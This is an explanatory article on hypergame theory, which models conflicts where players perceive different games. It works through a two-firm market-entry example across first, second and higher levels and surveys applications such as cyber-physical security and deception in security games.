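# Hypergame theory: modelling players who see different games

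## Games, common knowledge and players who disagree about the game

Hypergame theory is a branch of game theory for conflicts that the participants see differently. Peter Bennett proposed it in 1977. An ordinary game-theoretic model contains a single game that every player knows. A hypergame contains one game per player, which describes the conflict as that player sees it. These games may differ in who is taking part, what they can do and what they want. Analysts have applied the idea to wars, water management, supply chains and attacks on computer systems.

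### One game, seen by both sides

In game theory, a game is any situation in which what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a game by its players, the options open to each, and a utility function for each player, which gives every possible outcome a number that is higher the more the player likes that outcome. A player who settles on one option plays a pure strategy, while one who picks at random among several, with fixed probabilities, plays a mixed strategy.

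A newcomer, A, is entering a market with an established firm, B. A can enter by opening shops, by selling online, or by buying the supplier that provides B's stock. At the same moment, and without seeing A's choice, B can sign a long contract with that supplier or spend the money on a discount for its customers. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | Contract | Discount |
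|---|---|---|
| Shops | 2, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Online | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Supplier | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |

The numbers are invented, but they fit a plausible story. A contract serves B well against a rival with shops but badly against an online rival, which would leave B committed to volumes it can no longer sell. If A goes after the supplier, a contract keeps B safe and A has wasted its money, but without one B has nothing to sell.

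A player's best response is the option that gives them the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. A's best response to Contract is Online, which gives A a payoff of 4, compared with 2 for Shops and 0 for Supplier. A's best response to Discount is Supplier. B's best response is Contract against Shops or Supplier, and Discount against Online. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

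No pair of pure strategies in this table passes that test. If B signs the contract, A wants to sell online; if A sells online, B wants to discount; if B discounts, A wants the supplier; and if A chooses the supplier, B wants to sign the contract. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when players can mix strategies, so this game must have one in mixed strategies.

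Online gives A two points more than Shops whatever B does, so A never opens shops. Let p be the probability that A plays Online, and 1 − p the probability of Supplier. B's expected payoff, the average weighted by these probabilities, is p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p from Contract and 3p from Discount. B is willing to mix only if the two are equal, which happens at p = 5/7. Now let q be the probability that B plays Contract. A's expected payoff is 4q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + q from Online and 5(1 − q) from Supplier, and these are equal at q = 1/3. So A plays Online with probability 5/7 and Supplier with probability 2/7, while B plays Contract with probability 1/3 and Discount with probability 2/3. A's expected payoff is then 10/3 and B's is 15/7.

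Each player's mix depends only on the other player's payoffs. A's 5/7, for example, is chosen to leave B indifferent. A player who misjudges the opponent's payoffs will therefore get its own mix wrong, even if it knows its own payoffs perfectly.

The calculation also assumes that the payoffs are cardinal, meaning that they record how much better one outcome is than another. Ordinal preferences record only the order in which a player ranks the outcomes. Each firm in the table uses every number from 0 to 5 once, so the payoffs can also serve as ranks. Ranks are enough to establish the chase around the table, but the mixed equilibrium depends on the size of the payoffs. If A's payoff for catching B without a contract rose from 5 to 50, A's ranking would stay the same, but B would have to sign the contract with probability 47/51, about 92 per cent, to keep A indifferent. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt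 and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, note that hypergame analysts work with rankings rather than numerical payoffs because precise values for real-world outcomes are hard to defend. Conclusions based on rankings are safest where an equilibrium in pure strategies exists.

### What the players have to know about each other

Suppose every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may still think that nobody else knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives this example and calls the students' situation mutual knowledge. If one of them now says aloud that the instructor will be late, this becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in 1969, and Robert Aumann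 published another definition in 1976.

The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't mention knowledge, but knowledge matters in explaining why players would reach one. With two players, it is enough that each is rational and has a correct belief about what the other will do. Common knowledge that both are rational is often given as the explanation, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

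Players who choose simultaneously can get correct beliefs about each other's choices from custom or long experience. In a new conflict they may have neither, and then each player has to work out the opponent's choice by reconstructing the opponent's reasoning, starting from the game the opponent is reasoning about. B can rule out Shops only if B knows A's payoffs and trusts A to act on them. To count on B ruling it out, A must know that B knows those payoffs.

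The number of layers required grows quickly with the number of moves. In a story of David Hume's, two farmers have crops that ripen at different times, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. The one who must help first refuses because she foresees that her neighbour will have no reason to return the favour. She needs to know only that he is rational and that he knows the payoffs. In a game with four moves instead of two, the same backward reasoning requires that both players know the game, that both know this, and that both know that in turn, with another layer for whoever moves first. Assuming common knowledge of the game supplies every layer, so the theorist doesn't have to count how many are needed.

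Players who agree on every part of a game can still fail to coordinate. Suppose Ann and Bob each get 2 if they both pick the first of two meeting places, 1 if they both pick the second, and nothing if they pick different places. Ann goes to the second place because she expects Bob there, while Bob goes to the first because he expects Ann there. Both act sensibly on their beliefs and get nothing. They are wrong about each other's choices, but they would agree on every number in the payoff table. Bennett was interested in players who would disagree about the table itself.

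### Bennett's proposal

Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015), in *Hypergame Theory*, credit Bennett with coining the word "hypergame" in 1977. The word comes from a three-page note, *Toward a Theory of Hypergames*, in the management journal *Omega*. Bennett worked in operational research, which builds models to help organisations make decisions. Much of the early literature on hypergames appeared in that field's journals, including Bennett and Malcolm Dando's study of the fall of France in 1940. Bennett (1980), in *Hypergames*, developed the idea at greater length as a model of conflict.

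The conditions in which operational researchers work explain much of the theory. A researcher usually sits with one party to a dispute, hears that party's aims directly, and has to guess how everyone else sees the matter. Bennett and Tait (1993), in *INTERACT*, describe software for such sessions, which analysts were to run live with a client in the room. They avoided the word "game" in front of clients because it suggests triviality, winners and losers. They also deliberately kept the models small, arguing that a more complicated model needs more data, is harder to test and may be no more useful. They defined a separate game for each actor and allowed that these games might have nothing in common.

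Modelling each player's own view of the game was attractive partly because it could explain decisions that seemed foolish. Giesen and Bennett (1979), in *Aristotle's fallacy*, studied decisions in the oil shipping business that remained irrational in a conventional game model. Once they included what each party had perceived and what information it had, the same decisions were rational in the model. But an analyst with enough freedom to invent perceptions can rationalise almost anything, so the explanation is only as good as the evidence that the players really saw things that way.

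Kovach and colleagues write that a player can be wrong about the other players' preferences, the actions available to them, the presence of some players, or any combination of these.

A player can be badly mistaken about who else is playing. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2018) draws on Stuxnet, a computer worm identified in 2010 that attacked uranium enrichment equipment and fed false data to the control system to hide the attack. In the paper's model of an unsuspecting defender, the plant operator believes it is solving an engineering problem with no opponent. People may also divide the world into different actors, so that neither side's list of players is simply a shorter version of the other's. A footnote in *Modelling complex conflicts* (1991) mentions a hypothetical case of leaders who saw world events as the actions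 of religious groups and had to deal with others used to thinking in terms of nations or classes.

A player who is wrong about the available options has usually missed one. Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not recognise Scissors as a move. Under the ordinary rules, Paper then looks unbeatable to that player, since it beats Rock and draws with itself. A player can also imagine an option that does not exist or, as Bakker and colleagues point out, treat two actions as identical when someone else distinguishes them.

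Preferences are probably the easiest part of a game to misread, because nobody can observe them directly. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The players may be self-interested, altruistic, hostile or cooperative, and each type ranks the four outcomes differently. Someone who mistakes an altruist for an egoist can therefore analyse the wrong game even with the right number of players and list of moves.

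The base game G = (N, O, U) is the game as an outside observer with full information would describe it, where N is the set of players, O(j) is the set of player j's options, and U(j) is j's preferences over the outcomes. The subjective game of player i, which some writers call a perceptual game, is the game as i believes it to be, Gⁱ = (Nⁱ, Oⁱ, Uⁱ). Oⁱ(j) is the set of options that i thinks j has, and Uⁱ(j) is the preferences that i attributes to j. The simplest hypergame for our two firms is the pair {Gᴬ, Gᴮ}. Any component of Gⁱ can differ from its counterpart in G. When the difference leads to an outcome that the player did not foresee, hypergame theorists call this strategic surprise.

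Trencsenyi adds the restrictions that everybody knows who the players are and that nobody imagines options the base game lacks. These simplify the mathematics but would exclude both the Stuxnet case and the leaders with incompatible maps of the world. In Bennett and Tait's software, by contrast, every table belongs to a named actor, and none is treated as the true one. An analyst can predict what players will choose from their subjective games alone, but needs the base game to predict what they will actually receive.

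### The row that B cannot see

Now suppose that Supplier has never occurred to B, a condition that game theorists call unawareness. This differs from considering Supplier and dismissing it as far-fetched, because B could then still take a precaution against it. In symbols, O(A) = {Shops, Online, Supplier} but Oᴮ(A) = {Shops, Online}. B is right about everything else. It knows that A is there, what A can earn from the two options B has thought of, and what its own choices are worth against them. B's subjective game is therefore the base game without its last row.

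| | Contract | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Shops | 2, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Online | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In this game, Online still beats Shops for A in both columns, so B expects A to sell online, and B's best response is Discount. The only equilibrium is Online with Discount, at (3, 3), so neither player randomises. B expects a payoff of 3, more than the 15/7 it could expect if it saw the whole table. It also never plays Contract, which would protect it against the move it has not thought of.

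A sees all three rows. The tables don't show whether A knows that B's table is shorter, so we can't predict from them what A will do or what the two firms will end up with.

Some analysts would start with a first-level hypergame, in which each firm acts on its own table and assumes the other sees the same one. Others think the model must also include who is aware of the disagreement, which requires a second-level hypergame. Many game theorists would rather use a Bayesian game, in which players assign probabilities to one another's private information. An adviser to A alone might plan only from A's side, weighing several guesses about how B reasons.

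## The case for starting with two players who do not know they disagree

If neither firm knows that the tables differ, their conflict is a first-level hypergame. Among models in which players can see different games, this one gives an analyst the least to build, solve and find evidence for, which is the main reason to start with it.

### Two games, each taken for the only one

The pair of subjective games {Gᴬ, Gᴮ} doesn't settle the level of the hypergame by itself. The definition also needs a condition on what the players believe about one another. Bakker and colleagues write p(A, G) for A's perception of the game G, and p(AB, G) for A's perception of B's perception of it. In a first-level hypergame,

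p(A, G) ≠ p(B, G), but p(AB, G) = p(A, G) and p(BA, G) = p(B, G).

The players see different games, but each assumes the other sees the same game they do. A's payoff table has three rows, so A assumes B's does too.

Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, go further and assume that each player believes their own subjective game is common knowledge. A then also believes that B knows that A sees three rows, and so on without end. The players don't actually have common knowledge of the game, but each reasons as if they did, so an analyst can solve each subjective game by ordinary methods. In *Preservation of Misperceptions*, Sasaki and Kijima remark that nobody except "God" can know the hypergame, and in practice the analyst takes that position.

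*Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (2025) gives the usual definition for two players, in which at least one misperceives the game and neither is aware of the discrepancy. Trencsenyi uses a narrower definition, in which a player also assumes that the opponent has the same moves and ranks the outcomes the same way. That suits symmetrical games such as the prisoner's dilemma, but it would not suit the two firms, which have different options and know that they want different things.

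### Solving the firms' hypergame

An analyst can solve a first-level hypergame in five steps:

1. Write down each player's subjective game.
2. Find the Nash equilibria of each game separately, as if it were the only one.
3. From each game, keep only the action of the player who holds that view.
4. Put these actions together.
5. Look up the combination in the base game to see what each player receives.

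In the notation of Bakker and colleagues, the solution is the pair (x_A, x_B), where x_A is A's equilibrium strategy in p(A, G) and x_B is B's equilibrium strategy in p(B, G). Step 3 discards the forecast of B's strategy that is also part of A's equilibrium. B is solving a different game, so that forecast shows only what A expects B to do.

We have already done the first two steps for the two firms. We take A's strategy, the mix of Online and Supplier, from the equilibrium of the full table, and B's strategy, Discount, from the equilibrium of B's shorter table. So B always offers the discount, while A sells online with probability 5/7 and buys the supplier with probability 2/7.

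In the base game, Online against Discount gives 3 to each firm, and Supplier against Discount gives 5 to A and 0 to B. A's average payoff is 5/7 × 3 + 2/7 × 5 = 25/7. B's is 5/7 × 3 + 2/7 × 0 = 15/7.

| | A expects | A receives | B expects | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the full table | 10/3 | 10/3 | 15/7 | 15/7 |
| B does not see Supplier | 10/3 | 25/7 | 3 | 15/7 |

B receives 6/7 less than it expected, but on average it receives exactly what it would have if it had seen the whole table. This is because A, believing B to be fully informed, chose a mix that gives B the same average payoff from Contract and Discount. A gains 5/21 over the full-information result, but only by accident, since it does not know that B never considers the contract.

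B does suffer strategic surprise. Five times in seven it sees what it predicted, but the other two times A buys the supplier, a move that isn't in B's table, and B is left with nothing to sell.

The last step of the procedure needs B's payoff if A buys the supplier, but B can't provide it and it isn't in B's table. Sasaki and Kijima build the base game by taking each player's options and payoffs from that player's own subjective game. They point out that this doesn't always work, because a player may have no payoff for outcomes involving an option they don't recognise. Here the outside observer has to provide the zero. This problem doesn't arise when players are wrong only about each other's preferences, and much of the mathematics of first-level hypergames deals with that case.

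### Weak and strong equilibrium

The combination we have just found is a weak hyper-Nash equilibrium, because each player's action belongs to some Nash equilibrium of that player's own subjective game. In a strong hyper-Nash equilibrium, the whole combination of actions must be a Nash equilibrium in every player's subjective game. The firms' combination doesn't meet this condition. In A's game, a firm that was certain to face a discount would always buy the supplier instead of mixing, and in B's game, buying the supplier isn't an option. No other combination can meet the condition either, because each subjective game has a single equilibrium and the two are different.

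To find the weak equilibria, Sasaki and Kijima take the equilibrium actions each player has in their own game and form every combination of them. The strong equilibria are those that all the subjective games share, so any strong equilibrium is also a weak one.

The paper illustrates the difference with a couple arranging a date. He prefers boxing and she prefers a concert, but both would rather be together than apart, and they have to choose separately. He wrongly thinks she has no interest in boxing, so he goes to the concert to meet her. She makes the same mistake about him and the concert, so she goes to the boxing. In each person's subjective game they meet, but in fact each sits alone at the other's favourite event. This outcome is the only weak equilibrium, and there is no strong one.

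In a strong equilibrium, everybody does what everybody else expected. Sasaki and Kijima prove that, if players are wrong only about each other's preferences, every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of the base game. This is because players know their own payoffs, so a player who sees no gain from switching alone is right.

A weak equilibrium always exists if the game is finite and players may use mixed strategies. Sasaki, Kobayashi and Kijima prove this generalisation of Nash's theorem in *Mixed Extension of Hypergames and Its Applications to Inspection Games*. Every subjective game has at least one equilibrium, so every player has at least one equilibrium strategy to contribute. A strong equilibrium may not exist, as in the examples of the firms and the couple.

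The names for the weak and strong kinds are similar, so readers need to check which one an author means. Sasaki and Kijima, followed by Kovach and colleagues, call the weak kind a "hyper Nash equilibrium" and the strong kind a "stable hyper Nash equilibrium". Trencsenyi and colleagues call the strong kind a "Hypergame Nash Equilibrium". The two firms therefore have an equilibrium of this name in Sasaki and Kijima's terminology but not in Trencsenyi and colleagues', although nobody disagrees about the mathematics. Trencsenyi's later paper avoids the confusion by using the labels "weak" and "strong".

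An older way of solving these models, which Kovach and colleagues trace to Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel, looks for outcomes where the conflict could come to rest. An outcome is stable for a player who has no worthwhile move away from it. An outcome that a player doesn't know about also counts as stable for that player, who can't plan to leave it. If we consider only whether a player would gain by moving alone, the firms' hypergame has one outcome that is stable for both players, Supplier with Discount. A has no better reply to Discount, and B doesn't know that the outcome exists. The five-step procedure gives that outcome a probability of 2/7. The older method is for working out where a dispute ends up, and the five-step procedure is for a single simultaneous choice, so an analyst has to decide which of these the conflict resembles.

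### What the model saves

The simplest argument for starting at the first level is that each subjective game is an ordinary game, which the analyst can solve with textbook methods. Chaib-draa (2001), in *Hypergame Analysis in Multiagent Environments*, adopted Bennett's approach because it covers all types of differences in perception "while still allowing the model to remain reasonably simple". Bakker and colleagues report that in all the earlier examples they had seen, players had few options, and analysts found the equilibria by hand or by checking every combination. Trencsenyi and colleagues note that practical applications often simplify hypergames or flatten them, keeping the subjective games but dropping the tree of beliefs about beliefs. This is good evidence that users find the full hierarchy inconvenient, but it is little help in judging how much accuracy they lose without it.

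The amount of work depends on the number of players and levels. A hypergame with p players and n levels consists of pⁿ games, according to *HYPANT*, Brumley's (2003) thesis on software for analysing hypergames.

| Players | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 125 |

At the first level, each player has one game. At the second, each player has a view of every player's game, including their own, and each further level multiplies the number of games by the number of players again. These totals are upper limits, because some of the games may be identical. If A knew that B's table was missing a row, and B suspected nothing, the second-level model would contain four games but only two different tables. The analyst would still have to justify the choice of table for each of the four.

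People often recommend starting with both two players and one level, but the two restrictions simplify the model in different ways. Having fewer players makes each game smaller. If each player has three options, two players can produce 9 outcomes and five can produce 243. Each game also needs a ranking of those outcomes for every player in it, so a first-level model takes 4 rankings of 9 outcomes with two players and 25 rankings of 243 outcomes with five. Using the first level instead of the second leaves each game the same size but reduces the number of games. The number falls from 4 to 2 with two players and from 25 to 5 with five, so staying at the first level saves more work when there are more players.

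An analyst who faces a dispute among five parties can therefore simplify the model in two ways. One is to keep all five parties at the first level, which takes five large games and leaves out what the parties know about each other's mistakes. The other is to model only the two most important parties at the second level, which takes four small games but leaves out three parties, any of whom might have decided the outcome.

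The literature gives rather modest reasons for starting with two players in particular. Kovach and colleagues use two-player examples with few actions to reduce complexity and keep the figures clear, which is a reason for teaching with two players. For reducing a real case to two players, they pass on questions from Chris Huxham and Bennett about where the system's complexities lie, which participants are most important or influential, and whether the analyst can simplify while keeping the essential structure. If the analyst can't, the smaller model is a model of some other conflict. Still, research on the smallest case continues. *First-level hypergame for investigating two decision-maker conflicts with unknown misperceptions of preferences* (Zhao, Xue and colleagues, 2024) covers two players who do not know they disagree.

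A first-level model also requires less evidence. The analyst has to find out what A thought the game was and what B thought it was, and plans, orders and minutes may record both. A second-level model requires evidence of what A thought B thought, which is probably harder to find in an archive. This argument is stronger for a historian with access to both sides' papers than for a consultant who works with one party. The consultant can ask what that party thinks the opponent believes, but can't so easily find out what the opponent really believes, which a first-level model requires.

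Starting with this case also lets the analyst isolate the effect of a mistake. Chaib-draa describes two companies that would each like to coexist peacefully, but each wrongly believes that the other will be aggressive whatever happens. Both therefore turn aggressive and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Correcting only their beliefs about each other's preferences makes cooperation an equilibrium. Mutual aggression remains an equilibrium too, so restoring peace also requires the paper's further rule that players choose the equilibrium that is better for both.

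The same separation makes the first level a useful baseline. A receives 10/3 with full information and 25/7 when B has a blind spot that A doesn't know about. If A then found out about the blind spot, anything it received above 25/7 would come from that knowledge. Comparing an informed A directly with the full-information result would combine the gain from B's error with the gain from knowing about it.

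Bennett and Huxham defended deliberately simple models on different grounds in 1982. In Brumley's account of their argument, building a drastically oversimplified model is useful, even though it looks like a bad idea, because it forces the builder to decide which features to include and how the parts of the situation connect. This helps the builder understand the conflict better, and the model can be extended afterwards. The argument supports small models in general, so an analyst could accept it and still spend the saved effort on modelling a second level. It also relies on the builder extending the model later, which takes time that a client may not want to pay for.

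Simple models also take little work, so an analyst can build several. *The arms race as a hypergame* (Bennett and Dando, 1982) uses a handful of simple alternative models based on different perceptions that might lie behind national behaviour. When nobody can be sure what the parties believe, comparing a few crude models may be more honest than refining a single one.

The most developed first-level analyses are less crude than this defence might suggest. Aljefri's *Incorporating Misperception into the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* uses a method that represents a dispute as a set of possible states and the moves each party can make between them. Aljefri collects the options the parties perceive, builds every possible state from them, and marks which states all the parties recognise and which only some do. The analyst then examines each party's own game and predicts the equilibria of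 the whole, which fall into eight classes according to the misperceptions behind them. The method allows circular preferences and lets a party be mistaken about itself as well as its opponents.

Aljefri uses the first level for two disputes, the 2011 conflict between North and South Sudan over South Sudanese oil exports and Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956. For the Eastern Nile countries' dispute over the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, Aljefri uses the second level, where at least one party is aware of another's misperception. The thesis therefore supports the first level as the right model for some conflicts, but gives no reason to use it where there are signs that a party knew of another's misperception.

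### What the model leaves out

Starting at the first level requires less evidence, but it commits the analyst to a claim about what A believes B believes. An analyst who writes p(AB, G) = p(A, G) assumes that A is sure B sees the same game, which may be false. If the record contains no evidence on this point, the first level is a convenient assumption.

In particular, the equation doesn't let B suspect that A might have a move B hasn't thought of, so B never takes precautions against the unknown, as cautious people and firms sometimes do. The analyst can partly make up for this by giving B a different table and solving again. With Supplier added, for instance, B signs the contract a third of the time. But B is then responding to a threat it has identified, not to a vague sense that something is missing.

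Another problem is that the model doesn't determine what a player will do when that player's subjective game has several equilibria. In an example from Sasaki and Kijima, player 1 sees two equilibria, one worth 3 to each player and one worth 2 to each. Player 2 sees only the one worth 2, and so plays their part in it. Player 1 may do the same, or may aim for the better one and leave both with nothing. Both results are weak hyper-Nash equilibria. Sasaki and Kijima present the weak equilibria as a list of all the candidate outcomes, and an analyst who knows something about the players' habits may be able to shorten it.

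Ordinary games can have several equilibria too, but the weak equilibrium concept makes the problem worse because it combines the players' equilibrium actions in every possible way. Ann and Bob, for example, had two places to meet and agreed on every number in the table. Their game has two equilibria in pure strategies. If it is treated as a hypergame in which both subjective games are the same, it has four weak equilibria in pure strategies, including two in which they go to different places. So when there are several equilibria, a weak equilibrium with a bad outcome does not prove that anyone misperceived the game. The claim that the first level isolates the effect of an error holds best when each subjective game has only one equilibrium.

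Sasaki and Kijima also concede, in a footnote, that the assumption that players choose equilibrium actions is not perfectly convincing. A player who is rational, and who believes that the game and everyone's rationality are common knowledge, is only bound to choose a rationalisable action. Such an action is best against some belief about the opponent, where the opponent's expected behaviour can be justified in the same way. For the firms, this weaker assumption is still enough to predict B's choice. Shops is never sensible for A, so B expects Online and offers the discount. A's choice can only be narrowed to Online or Supplier, since each is best against something B might reasonably do. A then receives 3 or 5, and B receives 3 or 0. The prediction that B will leave itself exposed is therefore much safer than the prediction that A will take advantage two times in seven.

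That fraction also depends on cardinal payoffs, whereas rankings alone establish that B will discount. Sasaki and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller who may smuggle wine and a customs office that may check. The traveller gets 15 from smuggling unchecked, −35 if caught and 9 from staying legal. Customs gets −1 from catching a smuggler, −10 from missing one, 0 from checking an honest traveller and 10 from not checking one. In equilibrium, customs checks with probability 6/50 (12 per cent) and the traveller smuggles with probability 10/19 (about 53 per cent).

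Now suppose the traveller overestimates by one unit what a check costs customs, so that in the traveller's subjective game customs' payoffs from checking are −2 and −1 instead of −1 and 0. The order of customs' four outcomes hasn't changed, so an analyst with only rankings would find no misperception. Yet the traveller now smuggles with probability 11/19, about 58 per cent. Sasaki and colleagues prove that such equilibria move continuously with the size of the error, so even a tiny mistake about payoffs can shift behaviour a little. They also show that when a two-player hypergame has a single mixed equilibrium, it can be found by solving one ordinary game, in which each player has the payoffs that the opponent attributes to them. This works because each player's mix depends only on the opponent's payoffs, here as the player imagines them.

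They use the same example to advise customs to convince travellers that checks are cheap, for instance by advertising a strict attitude, so that fewer will smuggle. The advice is sensible, but it goes beyond a first-level hypergame because customs must know that the traveller's picture of the game can differ from its own, and must have some idea of what that picture is. No player in a first-level hypergame knows this, so none can set out to deceive another. The model can explain how B is caught out by its own mistake, and some accidents and misunderstandings need no further explanation. When one side planned the surprise, the model still describes the victim correctly, but not the planner.

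## The case for modelling who knows about the disagreement

A model of a planned surprise has to include what the planner knows about the victim's view, and a second-level hypergame does this. Each player has a first-level hypergame in mind, which consists of the game as that player sees it and the game as that player thinks the other sees it. At least one player knows that the views differ. The main argument for the extra level is that a player who knows this may act differently and do much better.

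### A hypergame for each player

Write Gᴬᴮ for A's picture of B's game and Gᴮᴬ for B's picture of A's game. The second-level hypergame of the two firms is H² = {Hᴬ, Hᴮ}, where

Hᴬ = {Gᴬ, Gᴬᴮ} and Hᴮ = {Gᴮᴬ, Gᴮ}.

Every player gets a hypergame of this kind, including players who suspect nothing. Kovach and colleagues add that a game is missing from a player's set when the player doesn't perceive that game at all.

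Suppose A has found out that B's table lacks the Supplier row, and B has no idea that anything is missing. Bakker and colleagues express this one-sided awareness as

p(AB, G) ≠ p(A, G), but p(BA, G) = p(B, G).

Gᴬ is then the full table, and the other three games are all the short one. A plays a hypergame, while B thinks it is playing an ordinary game. In our example A's picture of B's game is accurate, because Gᴬᴮ = Gᴮ, but the condition doesn't require this. A could know that B sees a different game and still be wrong about which game B sees.

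If both players know that their views differ, the equation for B becomes an inequality too. Knowing this doesn't necessarily help them. For example, one couple missed each other because he thought she had no interest in boxing and she thought he had no interest in the concert. Suppose each now learns of the other's mistake but not of their own. He still believes that she will choose the concert whatever he does, so he goes there. She likewise expects him to choose the boxing and goes there, so they still spend the evening apart even though both know that they see different games.

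### What the knowledge is worth

With one aware player, an analyst can solve a second-level hypergame as follows:

1. Solve the aware player's picture of the opponent's game.
2. Keep the opponent's action from that solution as a forecast.
3. Find the aware player's best response to the forecast, using the aware player's own game.
4. Solve the unaware player's own game and keep that player's action.
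5. Put the two actions together and look up the result in the base game.

If the aware player has the right picture, steps 1 and 4 solve the same game and the forecast comes true.

A solves the two-row table, finds that its only equilibrium is Online with Discount, and forecasts that B will choose Discount. In A's own table, A's payoffs against Discount are 1 for Shops, 3 for Online and 5 for Supplier, so A buys the supplier. B offers the discount as forecast, and the payoffs are (5, 0).

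| | A receives | B expects | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the full table | 10/3 | 15/7 | 15/7 |
| B does not see Supplier, and A does not know | 25/7 | 3 | 15/7 |
| B does not see Supplier, and A knows | 5 | 3 | 0 |

A's payoff rises by 5/3 between the first row and the last. B's blind spot alone adds 5/21, and A's knowledge of it adds the other 10/7, or six-sevenths of the gain. The blind spot doesn't lower B's average payoff until A finds out about it, at which point B loses its whole payoff.

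The second-level prediction is also firmer. At the first level, A mixed two options in proportions that depended on exact payoffs. At the second level, A can predict its opponent's choice and has no need to hide its own, so it has no reason to randomise. To work out what both firms will do, an analyst needs more evidence about beliefs than at the first level but, in this case, only rankings instead of exact payoffs.

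Chaib-draa gives a similar example, in which one player sees an extra option for each side. At first this player assumes that the other sees them too, and receives 3 while the other receives 2. A third party then reveals that the other player doesn't see the extra options. The informed player switches to the option the other can't see and receives 6, while the other receives nothing. Chaib-draa also describes a player who is unsure what the other sees and tells them about the missing options, after which both play the same game. A player who is aware of a disagreement can therefore either exploit it or clear it up, depending on what the players want.

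### Surprise and deception

A has surprised B without deceiving it, because B's blind spot was already there and A only took advantage of it. A would have deceived B if it had advertised for web designers to keep B thinking about online sales, because it would have been deliberately shaping B's subjective game.

Cheng, Chen and Hong (2021), in *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework*, build this distinction into a model. A defender, the leader, spreads a fixed amount of protection over several targets. The attackers, or followers, see the allocation and then choose what to attack. The defender knows that they are wrong about a number that affects their own payoffs. In the misperception version, the error has a passive cause, such as a disturbed sensor, and the defender can choose only how to allocate its protection. In the deception version, the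 defender first chooses which number the attackers will believe, from a permitted set that includes the true one, and then allocates its protection. The defender can therefore do at least as well as it would by telling the truth.

For a single attacker, Cheng and colleagues prove that the equilibria of both versions are also strong hyper-Nash equilibria. They assume that the defender gains from protecting a target and the attacker does better against an unprotected one, and they place some technical conditions on the permitted lies. The defender's allocation is what the attacker would expect in the game it believes in, so the attacker has no reason to doubt its information. The result can fail with several attackers. In one of their examples, the most profitable lie leads the defender to an allocation that makes no sense in one attacker's subjective game, and that attacker starts to doubt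 its information. One sufficient condition for a stable lie is that the defender can lure all the attackers to the target it gains most from protecting.

Strategic surprise and deception can therefore occur separately. In the first-level version of the firms' conflict, A surprises B by accident. The single attacker in the security game is deceived but never surprised, because everything it sees fits its false beliefs about the game.

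The firms' second-level result isn't stable in this way. Trencsenyi and colleagues extend strong equilibrium to the second level by requiring the outcome to be a Nash equilibrium in every game the hypergame contains, which here means all four. Supplier with Discount fails in the three games that have no Supplier row. It also fails in A's own game, because B would sign the contract if it could see the move. *hypergames 101*, an introduction on the Alignment Forum, calls an equilibrium "hypergame-destroying" if it gives some players unexpected information. A's purchase would have the same effect, because B would almost certainly notice the option afterwards.

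### When B sees it coming

A's plan relies on B being as ignorant as A thinks. Suppose B knows about the supplier and knows that A thinks it doesn't. B works through A's reasoning, foresees the purchase and signs the contract. A then buys a supplier already committed to B and receives 0, the worst payoff in its table, while B receives 5.

A false belief about a disagreement can therefore be worse for A than being unaware of it. If B signs the contract with probability c, A's average payoff is 5(1 − c) from Supplier and 3 + c from Online. A should therefore buy the supplier only if it thinks the probability of a contract is below 1/3.

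Modelling B's reasoning requires a third-level hypergame, in which at least one player is aware that another player is aware of a difference in views. Both firms now see all three rows of the base game, and the only mistake is A's belief about what B sees.

A could foresee this too. The resulting chain of reasoning follows the firms' earlier chase around the full table. At each level, one firm reasons a step further than the other has allowed for.

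| Level | Firm that is a step ahead | A plays | B plays | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | Supplier | Discount | 5, 0 |
| 3 | B | Supplier | Contract | 0, 5 |
| 4 | A | Online | Contract | 4, 1 |
| 5 | B | Online | Discount | 3, 3 |
| 6 | A | Supplier | Discount | 5, 0 |

The sixth level gives the same result as the second, and the same four outcomes then repeat indefinitely. Adding levels doesn't settle the outcome, because the base game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If a game has one, and each player's equilibrium action is the only best response to the other's, the chain stops changing once a forecast reaches that equilibrium.

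Bakker and colleagues apply the same contest to industrial control, where an attacker can falsify the readings an operator relies on. The operator chooses settings that minimise cost according to the readings, and the attacker adds the error that will raise the true cost most, within a size limit. If the operator doesn't suspect an attack, this is a second-level hypergame. An operator who expects the attack can work out the error the attacker would choose and subtract it from the readings. In what they call a "double bluff", the attacker anticipates the subtraction and picks an error that leaves even the corrected readings wrong. Each step puts another optimisation problem inside the previous one. The operator's task is especially difficult because the operator must reconstruct the attacker's calculation without seeing the true values the attacker started from.

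So an analyst needs a reason to stop adding levels. Muhong Wang, Keith Hipel and Niall Fraser, who set out the levels formally in 1988, thought three were enough for practical purposes. According to Kovach and colleagues, they held that further levels can be described but add complication and excess information without adding to the model. Trencsenyi and colleagues also stop at three, partly to keep the computation manageable and partly because experiments suggest that people seldom reason more than three levels deep. Those experiments are a good reason to limit a model of how people behave, but a weaker reason to limit advice to a player, who would like to be a step ahead of the opponent. The analyst must also still choose among the first three levels, and in the firms' case A receives 25/7, 5 or 0 depending on that choice.

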